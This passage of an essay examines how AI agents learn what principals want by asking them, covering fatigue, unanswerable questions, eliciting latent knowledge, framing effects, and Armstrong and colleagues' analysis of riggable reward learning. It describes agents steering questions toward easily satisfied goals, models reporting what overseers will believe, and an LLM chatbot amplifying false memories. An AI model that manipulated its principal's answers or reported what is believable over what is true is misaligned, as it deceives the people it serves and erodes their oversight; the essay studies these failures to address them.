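Fatigue causes a worse problem, because a learning agent learns from careless answers too. In the invented example, the principal who faces 200 questions approves 3.5 of the 5 bad plans on an average day. An agent that treated those approvals as preferences would conclude that its principal likes most bad plans, and would stop asking about them. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

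*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to measure how carefully the user is reading. If the user misses most of them, the agent should give that day's approvals little weight. Planted errors add to the user's burden, and some users would resent them. A less burdensome approach is to ask the important questions while the user is fresh, and to ask again later about anything serious that the agent learned from an approval that came after many others that day.

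## When the person asked cannot answer

A principal who is rested and reads every question carefully may still have no good answer. Suppose an agent handling a nurse's job applications asks her whether to accept a two-year post at a hospital in Tromsø, in the far north of Norway. She may not know what rent costs there or whether the contract lets her leave early. She may know all the facts and still not know how she would feel in a town where the sun stays below the horizon for about seven weeks each winter. Or she may never have decided how much her career matters to her compared with living near her parents, in which case she has no preference to report.

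In any of these cases she might answer "yes" anyway, and the agent would record it as something she wants. Replying to the collapse argument that the agent can ask relies on the principal knowing what the agent doesn't. Here neither of them knows, and what would help depends on why she doesn't know.

### Missing facts

Some questions ask for facts the person asked never had. Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied which clarifying questions about software problems a user could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the complete problem report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions met that test, and about the same share of questions from their own model did. The share fell as the number of questions rose.

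The answerable questions tended to ask for something small, specific and visible:

| The report could answer | The report could not answer |
|---|---|
| Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Provide a 10-line script that shows the problem | Describe your entire architecture |
| Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

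A stack trace lists the steps a program was carrying out when it crashed, and refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The differences between the two groups were small but statistically significant. The test also measures what people wrote down more than what they knew, since a real user could look something up.

The questions on the right fail for different reasons. A coding agent could find the execution order from the code more easily than the user could. "What would happen if you refactored?" requires a forecast, and "What is the optimal version?" requires a judgement that the user probably wanted the agent to make.

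The case is harder when the agent has a fact that the principal lacks. The agent can put the fact in its question, but this works only if the agent reports what it knows. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) explains why it might be hard to train an agent to do that. A model that predicts what Alice will say may have learned a great deal about what she is thinking. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a claim about her thoughts, and a model trained only on the predictions won't necessarily describe her thoughts. Christiano calls such knowledge inaccessible. He worries that a model trained to answer questions about it would learn to give whatever answer the trainer would find most believable.

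*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this worry into a research problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. Some of the AI's plans would end with a thief taking the diamond and the camera showing a fake picture. The AI predicts what the camera will show, so it must in some sense have worked out that the picture is fake. People could train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on cases simple enough that they know the truth. But two systems would pass that training and give different answers once somebody fools the camera: a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude.

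If the agent asking for approval is a human simulator, it will describe the world as the principal already believes it to be. She will approve the plan, and the agent will not learn from her approval whether she would accept losing the diamond.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that when developers can't mark some of an AI's answers, no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't mark its answers about sunshine. An AI that states its beliefs and one that predicts the developers' verdicts can both score perfectly on every answer the developers can mark.

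The theorem rules out certainty, but an honest agent might still be the likely result. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' internal activity usually recovered the correct answer anyway. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, which nobody would know in the vault case.

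Other researchers change how the model is trained. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels could match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies how good the model is told its overseer is, so that in use it can answer as if its overseer were ideal. Neither result shows that a model will volunteer an unwelcome fact in the middle of a job. This matters less in the nurse's case than in the vault case, because she can call the landlord and read the contract.

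Having the facts isn't always enough, either. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to its operator, who receives the same numbers as the drone but can't see any shapes in them.

### Consequences that are hard to judge in advance

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied affective forecasting, or predicting one's own future feelings, and found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study they conducted with colleagues, assistant professors predicted that they would be much less happy for years if they were denied tenure, a permanent post, than if they got it. But people who had been denied tenure some years earlier reported being about as happy as those who had got it.

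That study compared different people, so those who lost tenure might have been unusual. A 2003 study with Elizabeth Dunn followed one group of students over time. They predicted that their happiness would depend a good deal on which university house they were assigned to, but a year later those in unpopular houses were about as happy as those in popular ones. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that part of the apparent error comes from the questions, because forecasters may say how they will feel about the event, while researchers compare this with how people feel in general. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this, and the size of the error remains less certain than its direction.

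Whether the agent should ask depends on how bad each outcome would be. If the agent relies on the principal's own forecasts, it will often overestimate how bad the outcomes would be, so it will interrupt her too much and avoid too many risks. It could correct for this, but it would then be relying on what it knows about people in general and overruling what she told it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices the problem goes deeper than bias. Her best-known example is having a child. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they couldn't have learned without having it, such as what durian fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out her argument about the epistemic kind in steps, roughly as follows:

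1. Some decisions may lead to an experience unlike any the person has had.
2. Beforehand, she can't know what that experience would be like.
3. If she doesn't know what it would be like, she can't rationally judge how good it would be for her.
4. If she can't judge that, she can't rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to it.
5. So she can't make these decisions rationally.

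If Paul is right, the agent gains nothing by asking the nurse how much she would mind the polar winter, however well it words the question.

Dougherty and colleagues reject the third step. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement and don't know what it is like, but they know they would hate it. They can learn this from people who went through it, from how others behave, and from similar experiences of their own. In another example, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands of people have been in and all of them greatly valued it, so someone who knows nothing else about the closet can sensibly walk in. Testimony helps even when people disagree. If half of those who try durian like it, a newcomer can put her chance of liking it at 50% and decide on that basis.

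They also point out that Paul's argument would rule out too much. Accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood, so by the same reasoning nobody could rationally accept one.

Their reply seems right, and an experiment that Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues published in 2009 supports it. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they had seen his profile and photograph, though most people expected the profile to be the better guide. Only 25 women made these predictions, and a speed date is hardly a transformative experience, but the result suggests that an agent with reports from other nurses who moved north could predict this nurse's reaction better than she could. The agent would then be using knowledge of people in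 place of her answer.

Testimony is a weaker guide to personal transformation. Nurses who stayed in Tromsø may love the winters because living there changed what they enjoy, and a newcomer might not want that change. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision should rest only on a person's prior preferences when she foresees that they will change. Dougherty and colleagues regard this as an old problem for decision theory that novel experiences don't make worse. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, thinks the theory can be reformulated to meet Paul's challenges but accepts that philosophical questions remain. An agent can't settle them by asking the nurse, because her answer today comes from one of the two sets of preferences in dispute.

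### Preferences that do not exist yet

People leave many preferences unstated because nobody has asked, and there are others they have never formed. Stuart Armstrong's account of what happens to concepts in new circumstances helps to separate these two cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview for a podcast on AI safety, he describes an AI rewarded for images of happy people. In its training images, every smiling person has the word "happy" written across the picture, and everyone else has "sad". Later the AI becomes able to change the writing, so a frowning face can carry the word "happy". The reward could then be for the expression or for the word, and the training images don't show which. Armstrong wants the AI to notice this and produce both candidates. The person who set the reward obviously meant the faces, so asking them one question would settle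 the matter.

Other concepts have no single successor. Before modern physics, "temperature" covered both what a thermometer measures and how hot a day feels. Physicists now define it through energy and entropy, psychologists study the sensation, and each has a fair claim to the old word. Someone from 1600, asked which of the two he had meant, would have had no answer. Moral concepts may or may not have a single successor. Armstrong thinks a fairly straight line runs from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, even though the men who wrote the phrase intended nothing of the kind. But he doesn't believe human value has a true essence to be discovered. People have partial values, formed in particular circumstances, that often contradict one another. If he is right, an agent can't get a complete answer by asking better questions.

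Armstrong, with help from Rebecca Gorman, calls circumstances that people's values don't yet cover "morally underdefined". Suppose engineers could copy a dying person's mind into a computer, but the copy might lose its memories of the past year or have a subtly different personality. Most people have never needed a view on how much loss would still count as saving the person. Armstrong's favourite historical case is Abraham Lincoln's position in 1861. The US constitution didn't settle whether a president could stop states from leaving. Lincoln's predecessor had concluded that leaving was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers to prevent it, and both could point to precedents.

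Armstrong emphasises that these situations can be extremely important, since some require weighing a huge possible good against a huge possible harm. Smaller ones are common in ordinary life, though, and psychologists have found gaps in people's preferences over things as simple as a bet.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price each. Of 173 people, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Slovic later concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever features the method of asking makes prominent. An agent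 that asked these people which bet they preferred would get the opposite answer from one that asked what each bet was worth to them, even if both agents understood the answers correctly.

People will even give opinions on things that don't exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The *Washington Post* repeated the question across the US in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion, with 24% for repeal and 19% against.

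Answers to questions about invented issues can still carry information. In a 2010 study, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked people in Britain about such issues and concluded that respondents guess what the question probably refers to and answer that. Someone who distrusts the government may want any "Public Affairs Act" repealed. An agent could learn from her answer that she distrusts the government, but it would be wrong to record the answer as her view on the act.

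An agent may well collect more of these invented answers than a pollster does, because it asks mostly about what it can't predict, which includes whatever the principal has never thought about. Suppose it asks 30 questions and she has a settled view on 20 of them. If she also answers a third of the other ten, about 14% of her answers will be invented. If she has a settled view on only ten and answers a third of the rest, 40% will be. The survey rates may not carry over to questions about someone's own life, but the agent can easily reduce the problem by offering "I haven't thought about it" as an answer.

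### What might help

Several replies are available to someone who still thinks that asking can work. They help with different problems:

| Reply | Missing facts | Consequences that are hard to judge | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give more information | yes, if the agent is honest | partly, through other people's reports | hardly |
| Split the question into parts | yes | partly | hardly |
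| Try something small and reversible | sometimes | yes, if the trial resembles the real thing | sometimes |
| Postpone the choice | if somebody will find the facts | only if she gains experience meanwhile | yes, if waiting is cheap |
| Choose at random or average | no | no | only if little is at stake |

The agent can't tell from a hesitant "I don't know" whether the nurse lacks information or hasn't formed a preference. It can ask her what she would need to find out before deciding. If she says "the rent", the agent can look it up. If she has everything she asked for and still changes her mind every evening, more facts are unlikely to help. They may even create the preference, since whatever the agent puts first can sway someone who is making up her mind as she reads.

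Splitting the question works well for facts, which fits the finding that people can answer small, specific questions. The agent could ask separately about the rent, the dark and the distance from her parents. But someone still has to combine the answers. If she rates the career gain at 6, the distance at −5 and the dark at −3, the total is −2 and the agent should decline the job. If she hasn't settled how much living near her parents matters, she might as easily rate the distance at −2, which makes the total +1. Christiano also doubts that splitting will reach every fact. An expert may sense from years of practice that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, and may be unable to break that judgment into smaller reasons.

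A trial is the most direct remedy when consequences are hard to judge. Suppose the post is worth 10 to the nurse if she would like the life there and −10 if she wouldn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Accepting is then worth 0 on average, the same as declining. A fortnight in Tromsø in December, worth −1 to her in itself, might predict her reaction correctly 80% of the time. If she goes and accepts only after a good visit, the plan is worth 2. At 55% accuracy it is worth −0.5. The visit is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 60%, and it may not be, because she could enjoy two weeks of darkness as a holiday and still dislike living there.

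Some choices, such as having a child, cannot be tried out first, but others happen entirely through a series of trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love through a smile, then a coffee, then a dinner, with no single step that transforms anyone. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually in this way. An agent that proposed only small steps and asked after each one could therefore lead its principal somewhere she would have refused to go at the start. Each "yes" would be sincere, and she could reverse each step, but by the end she might no longer want to. To notice this, the agent would have to keep her earlier answers and ask her about the total change as well as the next step.

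Postponing the decision makes sense when someone's preferences are unsettled, because people sometimes work out what they want. Christiano and colleagues propose a version of this for very powerful AI. A person today can't judge the far future, but she can judge which of several possible versions of herself tomorrow she would trust to decide. That version picks one for the day after, and so on, until someone in the chain understands enough to judge the far future. In the meantime, the AI has to keep these people safe, keep their options open and gather resources they might want to use, but it doesn't need to know what they will conclude.

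They admit that small errors could add up along the chain, but reply that people already live this way, since each day's choices shape who decides the next day. Manipulation worries them more. Someone might watch a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant paperclip marketer and decide five years later to devote himself to making paperclips, though no step along the way looked wrong. They tentatively suggest comparing him with the many other versions of himself who happened to see different adverts. Nearly all of them would think a future full of paperclips was bad, so the AI should treat his conclusion as an accident. But they note that this would fail if most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, because the typical version of him would then be mad. The AI therefore needs some idea of the conditions in which people think well, and of what they would count as safe, before it can wait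 on their behalf.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The hospital will offer the post to somebody else if the nurse hasn't answered by Friday. Seven states had already declared secession by the time Lincoln took office, and a president who kept reflecting would have let them leave the Union.

When even asking people how they want to be asked doesn't settle the matter, Rohin Shah's last resort is for the agent to pick an option at random or take an average. The one merit of a random choice is that the agent can't bias it towards the result it prefers. If the person can't answer because they lack facts, such as the rent, choosing at random is unnecessary because the agent could look them up. If the consequences are hard to judge, a random choice ignores the testimony of everyone who has been through them.

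When someone's preferences are unsettled, a random choice is fair only if the options are about equally good, and being torn between them isn't evidence of that. If a nurse can't decide whether to take a two-year hospital job in Tromsø, an agent could test whether she is indifferent by supposing that the hospital adds a small bonus. If she were indifferent, the bonus would decide the matter. If she is as torn as before, something large is still unresolved, and a coin toss would settle it for no reason. Averaging works for room temperature, where 20 degrees is a sensible compromise between 19 and 21, but one year in Tromsø instead of two might give her all the upheaval of the move and little of the career benefit.

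Shah is probably right that hard cases of this sort won't matter much for most of what people ask agents to do. Nobody is harmed if an agent picks at random between two equally puzzling restaurants. But a random choice about the imperfect copies of dying people could as easily produce a catastrophe as a cure. An agent that falls back on random choice therefore has to recognise which sort of case it is in, and in a morally underdefined one the principal can't tell it how much is at stake.

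## How the wording of a question changes the answer

A principal who knows all the facts and has an opinion can still reverse their answer when the same question is reworded. This is a framing effect if the facts stay the same and only the description changes. An agent has to word its queries somehow, so it will influence some answers unintentionally. If it benefits more from one answer than another, it also has a reason to choose the wording that gets that answer.

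### Two descriptions of the same programme

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with nobody saved otherwise. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with 600 deaths otherwise. The two pairs of options have the same outcomes, but only 22% of the second group chose the certain one.

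Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people for sure then feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while 400 deaths for sure feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

The effect has held up well, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives pooled figures from more than 40 close variants of the problem, and *Online panels in social science research* has results from two online panels:

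| Participants | Chose the certain option, "saved" | Chose the certain option, "die" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| More than 40 studies pooled | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| Online panel, Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% | 33 points |
| Online panel, Prime Panels | 64% | 37% | 27 points |

A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found that wording affected answers by about the usual amount. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found a slightly larger effect, so living through a real epidemic did not stop the wording from affecting people's answers.

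The pooled figures allow a rough estimate of how many people's choices depend on the wording. If describing the outcomes as deaths only ever pushes people towards the gamble, then 41% would choose the certain option under either description, 37% would gamble under either, and the remaining 22% would switch with the wording. An agent that asked someone in that 22% only once couldn't tell which group she belonged to.

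Experts' answers also depend on wording. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. All three groups found surgery considerably more attractive when the question gave the probability of living rather than the probability of dying. Surgery was also more attractive when the question named the treatments, and when it gave life expectancy instead of the chance of surviving to various dates. These last two changes give people different information, so only the difference between the living and dying versions is purely an effect of wording.

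Wording doesn't always matter this much. Kühberger reports that messages stressing what people gain by doing something, or what they lose by not doing it, have very small effects on persuasion. In 25 studies about food, positive descriptions greatly improved people's attitudes but hardly changed what they intended to do. This is a problem for an agent that acts on what people tell it, because the wording may change their answers more than it would have changed their own behaviour.

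The simplest remedy is to give both descriptions. James Druckman tried this in 2001 by describing the certain option as one in which 200 people are saved and 400 die, and the effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this could be because people saw both words, "saved" and "die", or because they saw both numbers. Either way, giving both descriptions takes little effort, and an agent could do it in most requests for approval. The agent needs to know which outcomes have a good and a bad side worth mentioning, since it can't describe every outcome both ways.

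### Questions asked one at a time

Splitting a hard question into parts helps when the parts are facts, but it can go badly wrong when they are choices. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together:

- Either a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. Most people (84%) took the certain gain.
- Either a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (87%) took the gamble.

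The most common pair of answers, which 73% of people gave, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% gave, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The second pair is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the totals side by side, all of them chose the better one. In a further group playing for small sums of real money, 60% still picked the worse pair.

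An agent that asks its principal one small question after another may collect sincere answers that add up to a plan she would reject if she saw it whole. It can catch this by combining the answers and showing her the result. That is easy when the answers are dollar amounts, but when they concern a job, a house and a school, the agent would have to know how they affect each other.

### What a chatbot's questions can do

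A question can also slip in a claim. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, of which five contained something false. One asked about a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers dropped off the car, though the robbers had come on foot. The questions came from an online form, from a chatbot that read them out in order, or from a chatbot running on a language model. A control group skipped this stage. Everybody then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The figures give the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real:

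| Source of the questions | Straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false questions alone doubled the error rate, and it made no significant difference whether a form or a scripted chatbot asked them. The language-model chatbot asked the same questions but raised the error rate further. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone agreed that there had been a car, it told them they were right, added that the camera had probably caught the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. Any assistant that responds to an answer with "good choice" does a milder version of this. The gap between the misled groups and the control group shrank over the week, because the control group invented more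 details of its own.

An agent can plant an assumption in an ordinary question. "Which of the old reports should I delete first?" assumes that some of them should go. If a leading question makes people remember a car in a video of a robbery that had none, the video can show that they are wrong, but there is no such record to check a stated preference against.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much an AI agent's wording of a question changes what people say they want. The closest recent evidence is about prolonged contact with AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly 1,000 people talked with an AI system over 28 days, and the share who preferred AI to a human for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among people assigned to personal conversations and by 9.5 points among those free to choose their topics, but fell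 by 1.2 points among those who kept to impersonal topics. The overall change is small, and it might have happened because people found the conversations pleasant, which would be a good reason to change their minds. Still, the result shows that the preferences an agent learns from can change while it is learning them.

Another way around the problem would be to watch what people choose instead of asking them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people's choices conveyed their preferences to an AI better than prompts they had written, and that two choices were enough to match a prompt. They attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting a preference into words.

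However, people's choices also depend on how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and 42% took the $30. They offered another group a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who got through would receive either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. The overall odds and prizes were the same as in the first offer, but 74% took the $30.

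### Why a learner might steer the answer

So far the agent has swayed people by accident. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain how it could come to do so on purpose, with no goal except to achieve whatever the person asks for. They consider an agent that learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. It picks the course of action with the highest expected value, where:

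value of a course of action = sum over possible histories of P(history) × (reward for that history under the goal it teaches)

A history is everything the agent does and observes, including the answers it gets. The problem is that the history determines which goal counts, and the agent affects the history by choosing which questions to ask.

Take the nurse with the job offer in Tromsø, using invented numbers. If she decides to go, her agent only has to accept the offer, and it expects a reward of 10. If she decides to work near her parents, where there are few vacancies, it expects a reward of 1. Suppose her decision depends on the order of the questions. When the agent asks about her career first and her parents second (order A), she chooses Tromsø with probability 0.8. In the reverse order (B), she chooses it with probability 0.2. Then:

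- Order A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2.
- Order B is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

The agent prefers order A, and it would prefer it just as strongly if she were going to be miserable in Tromsø, because neither sum contains a term for how she would feel there. It treats her answer as the thing that makes a goal the right one, and then aims for the answer that is easiest to satisfy, without disobeying her or lying to her.

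In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10 points, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 points is more than 1, even though asking the father would score higher if the goal were already fixed, whichever career it was.

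They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, and counted the mother's answer as the correct one. Two of the results bear directly on asking:

- When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her anyway, because only a spoken answer could set its goal. It scored 9.5 where going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.
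- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as it hadn't asked, it could count itself half a banker, so it took the money and expected 4.9. Its true score was −0.1, against 0.9 for an agent that fetched the stethoscope.

Both agents could predict the answer. One asked anyway, which was pointless, and the other did not ask because the answer would have left it worse off.

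Language-model agents mostly don't learn a reward function as they work, so the result doesn't describe them exactly. But a developer who rewards an agent for finished tasks gives it a similar incentive to get a particular reply. The agent tidying the shared folders can finish if it says "about 300 links will need updating" and the principal approves, but it may not finish if it mentions the payroll. Training on that reward would favour the wording that leaves out the payroll, even if nobody intended it.

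### The condition that removes the incentive

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the goal the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. The nurse's agent fails this test because it expects Tromsø to win 80% of the time with one order and 20% with the other.

An agent can have a reason to manipulate the process that sets its goal even when that process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that changes its goal to making its own side lose. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

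The stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*. Here some fact about the world already settles which goal is right, and the agent can only find out about it:

P(goal | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions change what it sees but not which world it is in, so it can't change the right goal by asking differently. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

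The nurse's agent could meet this condition by treating her answer as evidence of what she really wants. Suppose it starts out thinking the two wishes equally likely, and knows how the order sways her:

| | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she says "Tromsø" if she really wants to go | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Chance she says "Tromsø" if she really wants to stay near her parents | 0.65 | 0.05 |

She still says "Tromsø" 80% of the time in order A and 20% in order B, but now the agent discounts the answer it has encouraged. After she says "Tromsø" in order A, it is only 59% sure that she wants to go, and after the same answer in order B it is 87.5% sure. With both orders, its average belief over her possible answers stays at 50% and the goal it expects to learn is worth 5.5, so it gains nothing by steering her.

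This repair requires the agent to know how the order of its questions affects this person, which is knowledge about people that it can't get by asking her. There must also be a fact about what she really wants, and there may be none if she has no settled preference. The repair also doesn't correct the scores. Suppose she says in order A that she would rather stay near her parents, and the agent is 87.5% sure that she means it. The agent still scores accepting the offer at 0.125 × 10 = 1.25 and looking for work near her parents at 0.875 × 1 = 0.875, so it will send her to Tromsø. The two goals need to be on a scale that reflects how much they matter to her instead of how easily the agent can achieve them.

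Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general method that works for any learning process. If an agent is told to pursue the goal that somebody *will* write on a note in an hour, it has a reason to write the note itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that somebody *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on, it learns nothing by forging the note. Similarly, the nurse's agent could aim at the answer she would have given to a standard set of questions that someone else fixed in advance. Someone then has to choose those questions, and a badly worded set would bias every answer, though the agent would have no motive to exploit the bias.

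If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking". Much of the appeal of asking people what they want was that it seemed to make this work unnecessary.

### Asking people how they want to be asked

Rohin Shah's suggestion for such cases was to go up a level and ask people how they want to be asked.

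Armstrong and Gorman answered that this second question has to be worded too, in a way that brings people's answers close to what some idealised version of themselves would say. The agent also has to know when to ask it. One possible rule is to ask it whenever the agent could get any answer it liked to the original question. But a capable agent might be able to do that from the beginning, for every question, including whether to move six centimetres to the right. So it still has to know which questions are important to people.

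The first objection is weaker than it looks, because influence can shrink from one level to the next. In the invented example, the order of the questions changes the nurse's chance of choosing Tromsø by 60 points. If the agent asks her which order she prefers, and can sway that reply by only 20 points, its influence over her final answer falls to 20% of 60 points, or 12 points. Its possible gain from steering her falls from 5.4 to about 1.1. Adding another level with the same 20-point influence would reduce that gain to about 0.2.

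Asking people how they want to be asked helps only if they are harder to sway on that than on the question itself, and they may not be. Tversky and Kahneman note that people are normally unaware of alternative descriptions and their effects. Ellis and Huang's participants often preferred the less accurate of two ways to convey what they wanted. Someone who asks her agent for the short version may be choosing the wording that misleads her most.

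A standing instruction would answer part of Armstrong's second objection. The principal could say once that she wants to hear the gains and losses together, and the agent could apply that to every question it asks afterwards. The agent would still need to decide which questions deserve longer treatment.

### Keeping the agent's goals out of the wording

Steven Byrnes worried that an agent that wants to get something done may frame its question to get the reply it wants. He proposed letting the part of the agent that has the goal decide to send a query but not control its contents. The person would receive a dump of data from inside the system and examine it with interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what a model's internal activity represents. They would then edit the agent's motivation directly. Byrnes also wanted the agent to have a separate motive not to manipulate people,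 and said he had not thought the whole idea through very far.

A system with no stake in the reply has no reason to slant the question, so using one addresses the right part of the problem. But the raw data it would send from a large model is far longer than any list of side effects, and nobody can yet read such data reliably, so something has to select from it and put the selection into words. A second model could do this if its training didn't depend on which reply the first one gets. Its wording would still have framing effects, as the survey form about the robbery did, but the errors would no longer all favour the first model.

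An agent that chooses when to ask a question also has some influence over the answer, even if it can't change the wording. A nurse may think differently about moving away on the evening after a quarrel with her parents than on the morning after a pleasant lunch with them. Asking non-urgent questions on a fixed schedule would remove most of this influence but cause some delay.

### Counting only the answers that survive rewording

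Economists have the same problem when they use someone's inconsistent choices to judge what is good for her. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed using only the consistent part of those choices. Under their rule, option A counts as better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is framed. If she chooses A under some framings and B under others, the rule does not rank them.

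If the wording pushes people in only one direction, as assumed earlier, the rule would rank the programmes in the disease problem for 78% of people and give no ranking for the other 22%. An agent could use the rule by asking an important question in two ways and acting only if the answers agree. If they disagree, the agent learns that the person's first answer was not a safe basis for action, which it could not have learned from one question. Tversky and Kahneman found that people want their preferences not to depend on the framing, so most would presumably like to hear about the conflict. In the disease problem, though, it isn't obvious which of the two answers a person ought to give up.

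Asking each question twice in different words doubles the number of questions, so this check is practical for only a few of them. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

It is harder to decide which differences in wording are only framing. The principal will let the machine move six centimetres if the question doesn't mention the cat, but will refuse if it does. Applying the rule mechanically would therefore imply that she has no clear preference about the cat. Bernheim and Rangel allow choices based on a misunderstanding to be discarded, and a principal who hasn't heard about the cat has misunderstood. But the agent has to recognise that leaving out the cat misleads her in a way that leaving out the dust doesn't.

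Sometimes two descriptions of the same act give a person different reasons even though the person isn't misinformed. Kühberger takes an example from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in which Agamemnon can see killing his daughter Iphigenia as obeying a goddess or as murder. Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to value the act differently under each description, even while knowing that both describe the same act. If he is right, when someone's answers change with the wording, they may accurately reflect that the person is torn.

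### Telling counsel from manipulation

An agent that avoided all influence would be useless, because good advice often changes what people want. If the nurse learns that the contract commits her to two years, she may no longer want the job. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes looks for a principled way to distinguish this kind of help from manipulation, and doubts that one exists.

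He thinks people usually trace an action back to whoever freely chose it. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, that seems to be Bob's doing. This gets harder to apply the better one can predict a person, because all of her wishes can then be traced to causes outside her. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

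Byrnes goes through several ways to make the line exact and finds fault with each:

| Proposal | His objection |
|---|---|
| Penalise any difference between what she wants and what she would have wanted had the AI done nothing | True and useful information also changes what people want |
| Allow influence that moves her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection | The result of such reflection may not be well defined, and aiming at it resembles ambitious value learning |
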